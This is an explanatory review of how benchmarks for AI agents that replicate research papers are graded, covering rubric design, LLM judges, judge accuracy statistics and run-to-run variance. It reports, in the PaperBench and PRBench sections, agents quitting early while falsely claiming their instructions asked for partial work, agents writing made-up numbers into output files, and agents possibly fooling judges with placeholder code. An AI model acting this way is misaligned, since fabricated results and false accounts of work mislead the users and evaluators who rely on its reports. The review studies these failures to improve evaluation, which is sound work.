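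They then set the weights so that related criteria don't count twice. In their model, each criterion has an edge, which measures how well it separates the better answer from the worse one, and an error. If E is the weighted sum of the edges and V is the variance of the weighted sum of the errors, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most exp(−E²/2V). Adding criteria increases E, but if their errors are correlated, V grows almost as fast as E². For *n* equally good criteria with equal weights and a correlation of ρ between the errors of each pair, E²/V is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) times what it is for a single criterion. When ρ is 0.5, this factor never exceeds 2, so even thousands of such criteria give no better a bound than two independent ones.

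Shen and colleagues model a choice between two answers, while a PaperBench judge grades one attempt at a time, but their point about correlation probably applies here too. The 1,815 execution leaves in the physics rubric must be closely related, since a single bug could make most of them fail. Placing related leaves under one parent with a fixed weight limits their combined influence, which achieves by hand part of what Shen and colleagues do with statistics.

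Their filter would need changing for replication. It is based on the assumption that the stronger model's answer is usually better, which is reasonable for chat. But a stronger agent may also be better at making a fake replication look convincing. A criterion that caught the fake could favour the weaker agent, and the filter would then throw out that criterion.

Other studies have also found that human-written rubrics work better. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of agents that write research reports, having a model expand or rephrase experts' criteria lowered agreement between the judge and human graders by 15–20%, while adding concrete examples to the criteria raised it. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, one study of 1,147 difficult comparisons found that replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy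 by 27% on average. The survey also describes evidence that one model's rubrics tend to be consistent with each other but differ greatly from another model's. If this holds for replication, Replica's scores may depend partly on the choice of Claude Opus 4.7 as the rubric writer.

Some evidence does suggest that models can write clear criteria. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), a study of coding agents, had a judge grade 100 criteria from each of two models, five times per criterion. The judge changed its verdict on only 2% of the criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 9% for Qwen3-32B, a smaller model. The paper attributes this consistency to its instruction to make every criterion self-contained and atomic, meaning that it covers only one thing. These results don't show that models choose the right criteria, and a judge can be consistently wrong.

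Replica's rubrics differ from the ones that did badly in the study by Shen and colleagues because the writer works from a whole paper, which specifies far more than a chat question does. Falck and colleagues also compared their judge with one that used the same general instructions for every task. The judge with the rubrics agreed with human experts at 0.19 and the other at 0.15, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The rubrics at least don't seem to have made the judge worse, but the difference is small, and the team deliberately chose tasks on which the two judges disagreed most.

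A compromise may be to show the model good rubrics before it writes its own. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models working without examples wrote sensible but generic criteria. Giving them rubrics for similar questions brought their criteria closer to human ones and helped judges pick the better answers. PaperBench's 20 rubrics could serve as examples, though no one knows whether 20 are enough to cover the variety of machine-learning papers.

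### Grading claim by claim

A rubric can also start from a paper's claims instead of listing the steps of the work. *VERITAS* (2026), by Haokun Liu, Filbert Aurelian Tjiaranata and Chenhao Tan, takes this approach. According to Falck and colleagues, the system extracts a paper's claims and judges each one against evidence from experiments that an agent has run. It covers 65 papers in computer science, social science, medicine and astrophysics.

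Claims are easier to compare across fields than criteria about code, which may help to explain how one system can cover both medicine and astrophysics. The grade is also closer to what readers usually want to know, which is whether the finding holds up. But it shows less about where an attempt went wrong. An agent that built everything correctly and failed at the last step may get much the same grade as one that barely started. The judge also has to decide whether the agent's experiment was a fair test of the claim, which PaperBench's rubrics avoid by listing the necessary steps in advance.

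*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) combines the two approaches. For each of its 85 claims, an expert wrote out the steps needed to reproduce it. A separate agent grades the attempt using these steps, the paper, the reference code if there is any, and a full record of what the agent being tested did. This keeps the expert's knowledge of how to test the claim without requiring a separate pass or fail for every detail, but an expert still has to write the steps for every claim.

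*RECLAIM* (2026) tests agents on the claims of machine-learning papers. It counts a paper as reproduced only if the run scores 8 or higher, a threshold set in advance, and reports the fraction of papers that pass. This fraction can differ from the average score. Suppose one agent earns half the credit on every paper, while another replicates half the papers perfectly and earns no credit on the rest. Both average 50%, but with a high threshold, the first has reproduced none of the papers and the second has reproduced half.

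Grading by claims could also be fairer when a published result is wrong. If an agent runs a sound experiment and the evidence goes against the claim, the judge can record that as a finding.

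## Grading with a language-model judge and checking the judge

A rubric lists what earns credit, and a judge decides which criteria an attempt meets. PaperBench's judge reads files and grades one criterion at a time. Replica's judge is an agent that explores the finished work and can run the code.

### Grading one leaf at a time

Starace and colleagues' judge, SimpleJudge, sends a separate request to a language model for each leaf in the rubric. The model is normally o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025. Each request contains the paper, both addenda, some of the preceding criteria for background, the leaf, and files from the agent's submission.

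Some submissions are too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. SimpleJudge first removes files that are unlikely to matter, such as installed software libraries. If the rest fits, the model receives all of it. If not, the model ranks the files by their relevance to this leaf, using file names and folder structure before it reads any code. SimpleJudge then adds up to ten files, highest-ranked first, until the window is nearly full. An agent that writes a correct encoder but saves it under an uninformative name could therefore lose the credit.

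The judge first describes what a correct solution would look like according to the paper, then compares the files with this description, and finally gives a grade of 1 or 0. Writing the description first probably makes the judge less likely to accept whatever the code does. GPT-4o then extracts the grade and a short summary of the reasons from the judge's answer.

Because every leaf comes with an explanation, a person can check any decision that looks odd. But SimpleJudge cannot run code or request another file, and it has to pass or fail every leaf even if it was not given the relevant code. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes grading software that lets the judge mark a criterion as impossible to assess. The user decides in advance whether such a criterion counts as a failure, earns partial credit or is left out of the score. Leaving it out would be risky in a replication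 test, because an agent could raise its score by making its worst code hard to find.

### What grading costs

Grading a typical submission with SimpleJudge takes about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and costs about $66. The average rubric has 416 leaves, so grading each leaf takes roughly 120,000 input tokens and costs roughly 16 cents. Most of the input is probably the same paper and files, sent repeatedly.

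Starace and colleagues estimate that a human expert costs $1,200 per submission, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour. This looks low, since grading by hand took them tens of hours per paper. At these prices, grading all 646 runs in their study would cost about $43,000 with SimpleJudge and $775,000 with people. The variant that grades only code-development leaves costs about $10 per submission.

Even $66 is too much for training. Grading each of Faraday's 53,000 or so training rollouts once at that price would cost $3.5 million.

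When Starace and colleagues had the judge grade whole subtrees at once, it cost about a tenth as much as full grading, because the judge made fewer decisions and so wrote far fewer explanations. But weighing many requirements together is harder than checking a single one. The published test covers only one submission, with three gradings at each depth, which is too little to show that the method would rank several agents in the same order as full grading does.

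### A judge that explores the workspace

When a rollout ends, Falck and colleagues run Replica's judge in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the finished workspace, with the same tools and computing resources as the agent being graded. The judge can start from the final plot, find the script that drew it, and trace the data back to the experiment, so it doesn't need the files to be ranked in advance.

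The judge can also rerun the code to check a claim. But it has only ten minutes, compared with the agent's hour, so it can seldom repeat the whole experiment. It can spot-check results by redrawing a plot from saved data or running a short test. PaperBench's clean rerun repeats the whole experiment, but its judge can only read the output.

Under most headings, each rubric describes for the judge attempts that would deserve 0, 0.5 or 1. One published rubric covers a figure from a 2000 paper by Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani on boosting, which combines many simple prediction rules into a strong one. The figure should show that the combined model is a sum of separate effects, one for each input. An agent that uses the right data but builds the model from more complicated rules gets about half marks for implementation, because those rules mix the inputs. A judge would have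 trouble seeing this mistake in the plot but can find it in the code.

The judge scores all five headings in one session. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a judge that grades several qualities together may confuse them, and their software makes a separate request for each criterion. In Replica, an attractive plot might raise the marks for implementation, or a suspicion of cheating might lower the marks for everything. Judging each heading separately would reduce this risk but could take five sessions instead of one.

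### Testing SimpleJudge against human graders

Starace and colleagues built a second test, JudgeEval, to find out how accurate SimpleJudge is. They took partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from a small development set, and graded every leaf by hand. They treated the human grades as correct and counted how often the judge agreed.

Suppose a rubric has 100 leaves, of which 40 deserve to pass. The judge passes 36, including 30 of the deserving ones. Four measures describe its performance:

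- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. Here the judge is right about 30 passes and 54 fails, so its accuracy is 84%.
- Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are deserved, which is 30/36, or 83%.
- Recall is the share of the deserving leaves that the judge passes, which is 30/40, or 75%.
- F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.79.

Accuracy alone can mislead. If only five leaves in 100 deserved to pass, a judge that failed every leaf would be 95% accurate but have zero recall.

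Starace and colleagues calculated the measures for each paper and averaged them. These are the F1 scores for the five models they tried, and for a judge that guesses at random:

| Judge | Overall | Code-development | Execution | Result-match | Cost per submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
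| o1-mini | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 | $72 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |

PaperBench uses o3-mini as its judge because it did about as well as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. The judge's overall F1 is 0.83, but it does much better on some kinds of leaf than on others. For a result-match leaf, it mostly has to find a number and compare it with the paper. For a code-development leaf, it has to work out from reading a program whether it does the right thing, which is difficult for people too. The judge is least reliable on these code-development leaves, where its F1 is 0.72. The agents of the time earned nearly all their credit there, so 0.72 is probably a better guide to the quality of their scores than 0.83.

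JudgeEval may also be easier than real grading. Starace and colleagues made its replication attempts by writing them from scratch or altering the original authors' code, so the attempts may not resemble what an agent submits under test. An agent may leave placeholder functions in its code or document work it never did, and SimpleJudge reads the documentation as evidence. Starace and colleagues call for tests on submissions designed to fool the judge.

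Human grades also contain errors. *Paper2Code* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a project to generate code repositories from papers, compared a model's ratings of the code with ratings by people, including the papers' original authors. Authors are well placed to notice subtle departures from their method, but they may prefer code that resembles their own. The project also had the model grade code with the original repository as a reference. This should help when a judge struggles to tell from the paper alone whether code is correct, but by the project's count, only 19.5% of papers at the leading machine-learning conferences in 2024 came with code.

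### What newer tests show

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues tested 18 models on 2,458 decisions of the kind SimpleJudge makes, where the judge sees an agent's work and one criterion and decides whether the work meets it. In 843 of the cases, the work is the full record of a coding agent's session, averaging about 49,000 tokens. In the rest, it is a research report that an agent compiled from many sources.

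Each judge's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of how often it passes work that deserves to pass and how often it fails work that deserves to fail. A judge that fails everything gets 50%, no matter how little of the work deserves to pass. On the coding sessions, the best judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, reached 89.4%, and human annotators averaged 90.5%. On the research reports, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 94.7%, slightly above the human average of 94.5%.

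The best models are about as accurate as a trained person on this test. The human figure may be slightly too high, since the final labels came from settling disagreements between the same two groups of annotators. But accuracy on the coding sessions varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.7, which writes Replica's rubrics, reached 85.0%, and several smaller models were below 75%.

The coding criteria cover things such as whether the agent completed the request, used its tools properly and followed the project's rules. Judging these is somewhat different from deciding whether a loss function matches an equation in a paper. Peng and colleagues also removed criteria that were ambiguous or combined several conditions, and a rubric for a real paper will contain some of these. The comparison still suggests that a judge built on a 2026 model would do better than o3-mini did, but it is unclear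 how much better it would do on PaperBench's code-development leaves.

One of their examples shows a typical mistake, in which the judge gives credit for generally good behaviour instead of checking a narrower criterion. The criterion was that a coding assistant should not reveal its hidden instructions. When a user asked for a secret key, the assistant refused but cited the hidden rule as its reason. The judge passed it because it had kept the key secret. A replication judge could similarly pass code that is sensible and well organised but implements something other than the paper's method.

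Other evidence suggests that judges err more often by passing bad work than by failing good work. *Idea2Plan* (2025) compared judges with human experts on research plans that models had written for 30 papers. Two annotators agreed on 88.4% of the rubric questions, and a third settled the rest. The best judge, GPT-5, reached an F1 of 0.937, but every judge tested gave more false passes than false fails. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash scored chatbot conversations 0.17 too high on average on a 0-to-1 scale. Plans and conversations are much easier to read than code, so the size of the error may not carry over to replication, though judges may still be too lenient there.

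### How grading errors change a score

A judge can be right about most leaves and still give a misleading replication score. Let S be the true score, the share of the credit that an attempt deserves. Let t be the true-pass rate, the chance that the judge passes a leaf that deserves it, and let f be the false-pass rate, the chance that it passes a leaf that doesn't. Then:

expected score = S × t + (1 − S) × f

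The first term is the credit the agent deserves and receives, and the second is the credit it receives by mistake. The formula also works for weighted rubrics if the two rates are the same for every leaf.

If the judge is right 83% of the time whether or not a requirement is met, t is 0.83 and f is 0.17. An attempt that deserves 20% then has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.83 + 0.8 × 0.17, or about 30%. One that deserves 80% has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.83 + 0.2 × 0.17, or about 70%. A worthless attempt would get 17% on average and a perfect one 83%. The judge's errors raise low scores and lower high ones, so the 60-point gap between the first two attempts shrinks to 40 points.

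These rates are assumptions chosen to match the overall F1 of 0.83, which doesn't determine either rate. The next table compares this judge with a lenient one (t = 0.93, f = 0.27) and a strict one (t = 0.73, f = 0.07). All three have a balanced accuracy of 83%.

| True score | Even-handed judge | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 27% | 7% |
| 20% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
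| 80% | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| 100% | 83% | 93% | 73% |

The judge multiplies every difference between attempts' scores by t − f, its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, which equals twice its balanced accuracy minus one. Here that factor is 0.66. A judge that matched GPT-5.4's balanced accuracy of 89.4% would multiply differences by 0.79. Leniency shifts all scores together, so it affects estimates of how much of a paper an agent replicated but not comparisons between agents, as long as the judge is equally lenient to all of them.

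Averaging over many leaves does not remove these distortions. If a rubric had 416 equally weighted leaves and the judge's errors were independent, random error would typically move the score by only about 1.8 percentage points. The shift from 20% to 30% is much larger, and it would be the same with ten times as many leaves. Peng and colleagues found that taking the majority verdict of several gradings improved accuracy but that each extra grading helped less, as one would expect if repetition removes the judge's random errors but not its bias.

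However, PaperBench's results show that the false-pass rate cannot be 17% for every attempt. As the agent rather than the judge, o3-mini scored 2.6% on average, whereas the formula gives at least 17% for any attempt. The false-pass rate for those attempts must have been below about 3%. Many were probably so incomplete that they were easy to grade correctly, and an attempt without a script for the clean rerun automatically fails all its execution and result-match leaves.

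False passes are probably more common when an agent has written a lot of plausible code that is subtly wrong. If so, the judge's errors favour agents that write such code. Suppose one agent deserves 30% and another deserves 25%, and the judge wrongly passes 10% of the first agent's bad leaves and 20% of the second's. If the judge correctly passes 83% of both agents' good leaves, their expected scores are 32% and 36%, so the worse agent scores higher.

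In a study by Rao and Callison-Burch, two judges treated systems unequally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded reports from three commercial research systems against the same 931 criteria and agreed on 78.5% of the decisions. Gemini gave every system a higher score than Claude did, but by different amounts. OpenAI's system got 62% from Claude and 77% from Gemini, while Grok's got 58% and 62%. Both judges ranked the three systems in the same order, but the difference between the top two was statistically significant only under Claude. Replication scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even when the rubric is the same.

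### Do people agree with Replica's judge?

No human has graded each criterion in Replica, so JudgeEval's approach doesn't suit it. Falck and colleagues instead asked researchers to rank attempts from best to worst and compared those rankings with the judge's. They recruited people who had finished or were doing a PhD, preferably with a paper at a leading machine-learning conference, and paid them £150 per task.

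Twenty people supplied 117 rankings, but only 76, from 19 people, test the judge against human opinion across attempts of varied quality. The other 41 belong to a separate study of which agent people prefer. Each of the 76 rankings covered six attempts at one figure: four from different stages of Faraday's training, one from Claude and one from Codex. The rankers did not know which agent had made each attempt, but they had the paper, the original figure, the code and the full log. They were told to concentrate on the science and trust their own judgement.

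The team measured agreement with Kendall's τ. For two rankings of the same attempts, it takes every possible pair of attempts and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Six attempts form 15 pairs, so two rankings that agree on nine pairs and disagree on six have a τ of 0.2. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

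The study also included the plain-prompt judge, the version with general instructions and no rubric.

| Comparison | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two runs of the plain-prompt judge | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| The rubric judge and a person | 0.19 | 60% |
| The plain-prompt judge and a person | 0.15 | 58% |

Falck and colleagues' judge orders a pair of attempts as a person would about six times in ten, where chance would give five. People don't agree with each other much more often, so no judge could have scored very highly on this test. The result is much weaker than the claim that heads their results, that the judge "reliably captures human taste", although they also note several tasks on which it disagrees with people.

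The rubrics' advantage over the plain prompt is also uncertain. Where the two judges clearly disagreed about a pair, people sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time. If people had no preference between the judges, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so chance could plausibly explain it.

The choice of tasks probably lowered both judges' agreement with people. The team began with 131 figures that a general machine-learning expert could assess and kept those on which both judges gave the six attempts widely spread scores. It then took the ten on which the judges disagreed most, with at most one per paper. When two judges order a pair of attempts oppositely, a person must agree with exactly one of them, so the judges' agreement with people on such pairs averages 50%, however good either judge is. That is zero on the τ scale, so a sample with many disputed pairs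 pulls the judges' average towards zero. On ordinary tasks, agreement with people may well be higher than 0.19, but we can't tell from this study how much higher. All ten tasks also came from the training set, so the comparison doesn't cover the held-out science figures.

The rubric judge's clearest strength is consistency. Two runs of it agree far more than the judge and a person do, so random variation between runs cannot explain most of the disagreement with people. A standard correction for noisy measurements divides the observed agreement by the square root of the product of the two sides' consistency. This gives 0.19/√(0.66 × 0.30) = 0.43 for the rubric judge and 0.15/√(0.46 × 0.30) = 0.40 for the plain-prompt judge. The correction is meant for ordinary correlations, so it is only a rough guide here. The small difference suggests that rubrics mainly make the judge more consistent, which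 is useful in training, and do little to bring its preferences closer to people's.

Specific questions have more definite answers than overall comparisons do. Peng and colleagues' two groups of annotators agreed on 90% of individual criteria, whereas two of Falck and colleagues' researchers agreed on only 65% of pairs when ranking whole attempts. Falck and colleagues didn't ask people to grade attempts against Replica's rubrics, so a disagreement between the judge and a person could mean either that the judge applied the rubric wrongly or that the rubric rewards things the person doesn't value. A better study would have a few experts score the same attempts under the same five headings, which would separate these explanations and show which headings the judge gets wrong.

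## Running agents and reading their scores

Besides the judge's errors, a replication score depends on the program that runs the model and on luck, neither of which has much to do with how good the model is. The first PaperBench results show how large both effects can be.

### The first PaperBench results

In April 2025, Starace and colleagues published scores for six models on all 20 papers, with three runs of up to 12 hours per paper and o3-mini as the judge.

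A language model needs a program, often called a scaffold or harness, to carry out its commands and return the output. The main experiment used BasicAgent, which gives the model a command line, a way to run Python, a web browser and a tool for reading long files a page at a time. A run lasts until the time is up or the model ends it.

In the logs that the researchers read, every model except Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stopped early, claiming that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve. The models often justified stopping by claiming that their instructions asked only for a partial replication. The researchers therefore wrote a second program, IterativeAgent, which removes the option to stop and tells the model at every turn to take only the next step. They tried it on three of the models.

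| Model | Score with BasicAgent | Score with IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | not run |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | not run |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | not run |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

Switching to IterativeAgent nearly doubled o1's score and more than tripled o3-mini's, but Sonnet's fell by about a quarter. Sonnet scored highest with the earlier program and o1 with IterativeAgent, so we can't tell from these scores which is better at replication. IterativeAgent both removed the option to stop and changed the wording of the instructions. Starace and colleagues think they tuned the wording in a way that suited OpenAI's models. They suspect that Sonnet would have outscored o1 if they had removed the option to stop without changing the instructions, but they did not test this.

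A PaperBench score therefore depends on both the model and the program that runs it. Starace and colleagues say that their results are only a baseline and that better programs would raise them. If companies use the test to decide when a model needs stricter precautions, a poor program could make a capable model look safe.

Later studies have found smaller effects. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 tasks based on physics papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 34% when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own program, and 28.5% in another program, OpenCode. On Replica, Falck and colleagues found that instructions Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote for Codex over 24 rounds did not do meaningfully better than the originals. Much of o1's gain probably came from no longer quitting early, and a mature coding program may already prevent such basic mistakes, so perhaps there was less to fix.

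### Comparing agents with people

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had finished or were doing a PhD in machine learning. The researchers collected three attempts at each of four papers, and assigned participants to the papers they felt most confident about. Participants worked part-time over four weeks, and in most cases had the same kind of GPU as the agents. They could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, but not the forbidden sites. After a week, the researchers graded the three attempts at each paper and let only the best one continue.

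On three of the papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The attempt at the fourth paper ended after 24 hours. These hours include time when experiments ran unattended.

The researchers also let o1 work for 36 hours and graded its files at several points. It scored higher than the people at first, because they spent the early hours reading and understanding the paper. But o1's score mostly flattened after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours. Starace and colleagues conclude that o1 could write a lot of code quickly but could not work out how to improve it. Its average over all 20 papers supports this, since it scored 26.0% with 36 hours, only 1.6 points more than with 12.

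The human score is the best of three attempts, while o1's appears to be an average over repeated runs, which favours the humans. Taking o1's best run on each paper instead of its average raises its 12-hour score over the 20 papers from 24.4% to 29.8%. An advantage of about five points would explain a third of the gap between the humans' 41.4% and o1's 26.6%.

The human score of 41.4% comes from only three papers, so an agent that averages 45% over all 20 has not necessarily beaten these people. It would have to beat them on the same three papers. The human score is also for 48 hours of work, so it isn't the most that a human could achieve. It is still a useful guide to the scale, because it shows that people with the right training and an AI assistant earned less than half of the credit in that time.

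### How much scores vary from run to run

One of the 20 papers presents a method for inferring the settings of a simulator from its output. Starace and colleagues ran o3-mini on this paper three times with IterativeAgent, and the runs scored 68.0%, 54.2% and 14.4%.

The average is 45.5%. To find out how far this average might be from the one that many more runs would give, we first estimate the variance of a single run:

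s² = [(0.680 − 0.455)² + (0.542 − 0.455)² + (0.144 − 0.455)²] / (3 − 1) = 0.077

The standard deviation is therefore about 0.28. Dividing it by the square root of the number of runs gives the standard error of the average, 0.28/√3 = 0.16. The average is 45.5%, give or take 16 points, and that margin is itself uncertain because it comes from only three runs.

The PaperBench paper reports 0.131 instead of 0.16 because it divides by 3 rather than 2 in the first step. Dividing by n − 1 is usual for a sample because runs lie closer to their own average than to the true one. With three runs, dividing by n makes the standard error about 18% too small.

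The 68% is the highest score that Starace and colleagues list for any single run, and it came from the model that finished last in their main comparison. This one paper accounts for 2.3 of the 8.5 points that o3-mini scored with IterativeAgent.

How many runs does a comparison need? Suppose two agents differ by d on average, and s is the standard deviation of one run for each agent. If each agent has n runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is s√(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, d has to be about 2.8 times this standard error. Solving for n gives

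n ≈ 16s²/d²

On the simulator paper, an extreme case with a standard deviation of 28 points, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 125 runs per agent. For o1 with IterativeAgent, the median standard deviation on a paper is about 5.6 points, so five runs per agent would be enough.

Averaging over 20 papers removes much of the noise. The full-test average varies from run to run with a standard deviation of a little under two points, for o1 and o3-mini with IterativeAgent and for Sonnet with BasicAgent. Putting 1.8 points into the formula gives these numbers of runs of the whole test:

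| Difference to detect | Runs per agent |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 to 3 |
| 3 points | about 6 |
| 1 point | about 50 |

The formula is rough for so few runs and probably a little optimistic. With three runs per agent, Starace and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about four points or more. They could therefore tell o1 from o3-mini, but not DeepSeek-R1 (6.0%) from GPT-4o (4.1%) if their scores vary as much. Low scores probably vary less, since there is less room below them. One run of o1 over the 20 papers costs $8,000, so six runs would cost $48,000.

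The published standard errors look too small. For o1 with IterativeAgent, the paper reports 0.7 points, but recalculating from the individual runs gives 1.1. Sonnet's individual runs with BasicAgent average 19.8%, but the headline score is 21.0%. Neither difference affects the ranking, but both are as large as the improvements that developers of later agents might claim.

Repeating runs does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of papers. With IterativeAgent, o1 averaged 47% on the simulator paper and 10% on a paper about fine-tuning agents trained by reinforcement learning. If the 20 papers were a random sample of suitable papers, the spread in scores across them would alone give o1's overall score a standard error of about 2.4 points, twice the error from variation between runs. This matters more for predicting how an agent will do on new research than for comparing two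 agents on the same papers, since a paper that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

### Scores that cover only the code

PaperBench's cheaper variant, Code-Dev, grades the code without running it. On Code-Dev, o1 with IterativeAgent scored 43.4%, compared with 24.4% on the full test. A score reported only as a PaperBench result could come from either version, and the gap between the versions is larger than the gap between most models' scores.

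Systems that turn papers into code have often used this variant. Seo and colleagues built their system to write only source code, so they had to prompt a coding agent to add the script that PaperBench requires. *AutoReproduce* (2025) describes a system that normally debugs the code it writes, but skips that step on Code-Dev because nobody runs the result. It reports higher scores than the systems it was compared with. These are fair uses of the variant, but writing code that never has to work is a different task from spending 12 hours running experiments. *AutoReproduce* also argues that grading code against a description in words can reward broad similarity instead of precise replication.

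### What newer agents can do

The first PaperBench scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest, since agents have improved so much on related tests such as CORE-Bench. Three tests from 2026, which differ in almost every respect, give a more recent picture: PRBench, Replica, and the one in *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026), which covers whole research systems.

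| Test | Material | Time per attempt | Grader | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 20 machine-learning papers | Up to 12 hours in the main experiment | o3-mini | Weighted share of detailed criteria |
| PRBench | 30 tasks from physics papers | Up to between 13 minutes and 6 hours, depending on the task | An agent with experts' code and results | Mostly the accuracy of the numbers |
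| Replica | 310 figures from 100 papers | Up to 1 hour | GPT-5.5 | Average of five headings |
| MLReplicate | 8 machine-learning papers | About 4 minutes to 8 hours used | Automated reviewers, then people | Quality of a written manuscript |

PaperBench and PRBench use different papers, time limits and grading, so scores of 24% on PaperBench and 34% on PRBench don't show that agents improved by ten points.

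#### Physics papers

PRBench's tasks come from more than 20 research groups at Peking University. Before a paper became a task, an expert reproduced its results, and a second expert checked them. So, unlike in PaperBench, a full replication is known to be possible. The agent receives the paper and a description of the output files, but not the expert's code.

A grading agent then scores four parts of the attempt. The total is

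score = 0.05 × understanding + 0.30 × code + 0.60 × data + 0.05 × completeness

where data is the agreement between the agent's numbers and the expert's. Qiu and colleagues ran each agent three times per task. The best agent, GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex, scored 78% for understanding the method, 43% for code, 21% for data and 92% for completeness, which gives 34%. With equal weights the same work would score 58.5%. Four open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, scored between 18% and 21% in OpenCode. The fair comparison for them is GPT-5.3-Codex's 28.5% in that program.

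Qiu and colleagues also counted an attempt as a complete success if it scored above 90% on all four parts. No agent managed this on any task.

Often the agent identified the right equations but made a small mistake in the code. In one task it left out a factor of *i*, the square root of −1, which invalidated a whole array of results. In another it missed a step before a Fourier transform, which shifted a laser pulse 500 femtoseconds from its correct position at the centre of the output. Such programs often ran without an error message, so the agent had little reason to suspect a mistake, and it almost never traced a strange result back to its cause.

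Agents also filled gaps in a paper with whatever is most common today. One paper on the force that binds quarks described its particles by their mass, but the agent switched to a modern formulation that uses a parameter called κ. It then mistook the paper's symbol *k*, which meant something else, for κ. A human student might make the same mistake, but would probably notice when the numbers came out wrong.

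In several tasks the agent gave up on a simulation that wouldn't run and wrote made-up numbers into the output files, although its instructions forbade this. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents lose track of their early instructions over a long run. These attempts tended to score very low for data, since the grader could compare their numbers with the correct ones.

PRBench's weights make it a much harsher test than one that gives most credit for plausible code, which seems right for physics. But the 34% is dated, since it comes from a model older than the GPT-5.5 that Falck and colleagues used.

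#### Claims in materials science

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* tested five combinations of model and program on its 85 claims. Success was low overall, and much lower when the agent had only the paper than when it also had materials such as the original code. Agents often failed to work out the full procedure from the text or to finish a long sequence of simulation and analysis. The first failure fits what Kim and colleagues found with missing functions.

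#### Whole manuscripts

Gaddipati and colleagues tested six systems that try to do research from start to finish and write it up. They summarised eight papers that won awards at ICML 2025 and converted each summary into the input each system requires. The systems mostly ran on GPT-4o and o3-mini, so the results are a poor guide to current models.

The 48 attempts produced 45 manuscripts, eight of which were too short to review. Automated reviewers accepted ten of the remaining 37. Three people then reviewed each of the ten and mostly recommended rejection. Across the ten papers, the people's overall ratings and the automated reviewers' correlated at only 0.29, which is not statistically significant for so few papers.

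The paper also gives a figure of 59% for fabricated or unsupported claims. In the abstract, this is a share of the automated acceptances, but in the results section it is a share of all the human evaluations. It is more likely to be a share of the individual reviews, since 59% of ten papers is not a whole number.

MLReplicate has little to do with rebuilding a paper's experiments, so its results can't be compared with a replication score. Two of its eight papers are position papers that argue for a policy, one system runs no experiments, and nobody checks whether the experiments reported in the manuscripts were run. Gaddipati and colleagues conclude that a system's design matters more than how much computing it uses, because the cheapest system did better with human reviewers than the most expensive one. But the cheapest system is the one that runs no experiments, and the most expensive had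 only one paper in the human review.

#### Frontier models on Replica

Replica gives the most recent results for general-purpose agents. Falck and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese company Z.ai) in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Each agent made eight attempts at every figure, about 2,500 in all, so the averages depend much less on luck than PaperBench's, which come from 60 runs per model.

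Claude was the strongest of the three, though none came close to the maximum score. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was small, at least on the held-out science figures. Faraday, the agent trained on Replica, beat Claude on those by 6% on average and GPT-5.5 by 8%, so Claude and GPT-5.5 are about 2% apart. Papers on language models were the hardest for all the agents and classical statistics papers the easiest, and the science papers were generally harder than the machine-learning ones. The agents could rank differently on PaperBench, which requires rebuilding a whole paper.

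GPT-5.5 was also the judge, so it graded its own attempts as well as the other models'. If it gives higher scores to work like its own, Claude's real lead is larger than the measured one. But another Claude model wrote the rubrics, which could favor Claude. Having a different company's model regrade the same attempts would help show whether a gap of 2% reflects a real difference.

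## Training an agent on the judge's score

A test uses the judge's score once, to describe an agent, but a training algorithm uses such scores thousands of times to change the agent's model. Errors in the grades can therefore change what the model learns.

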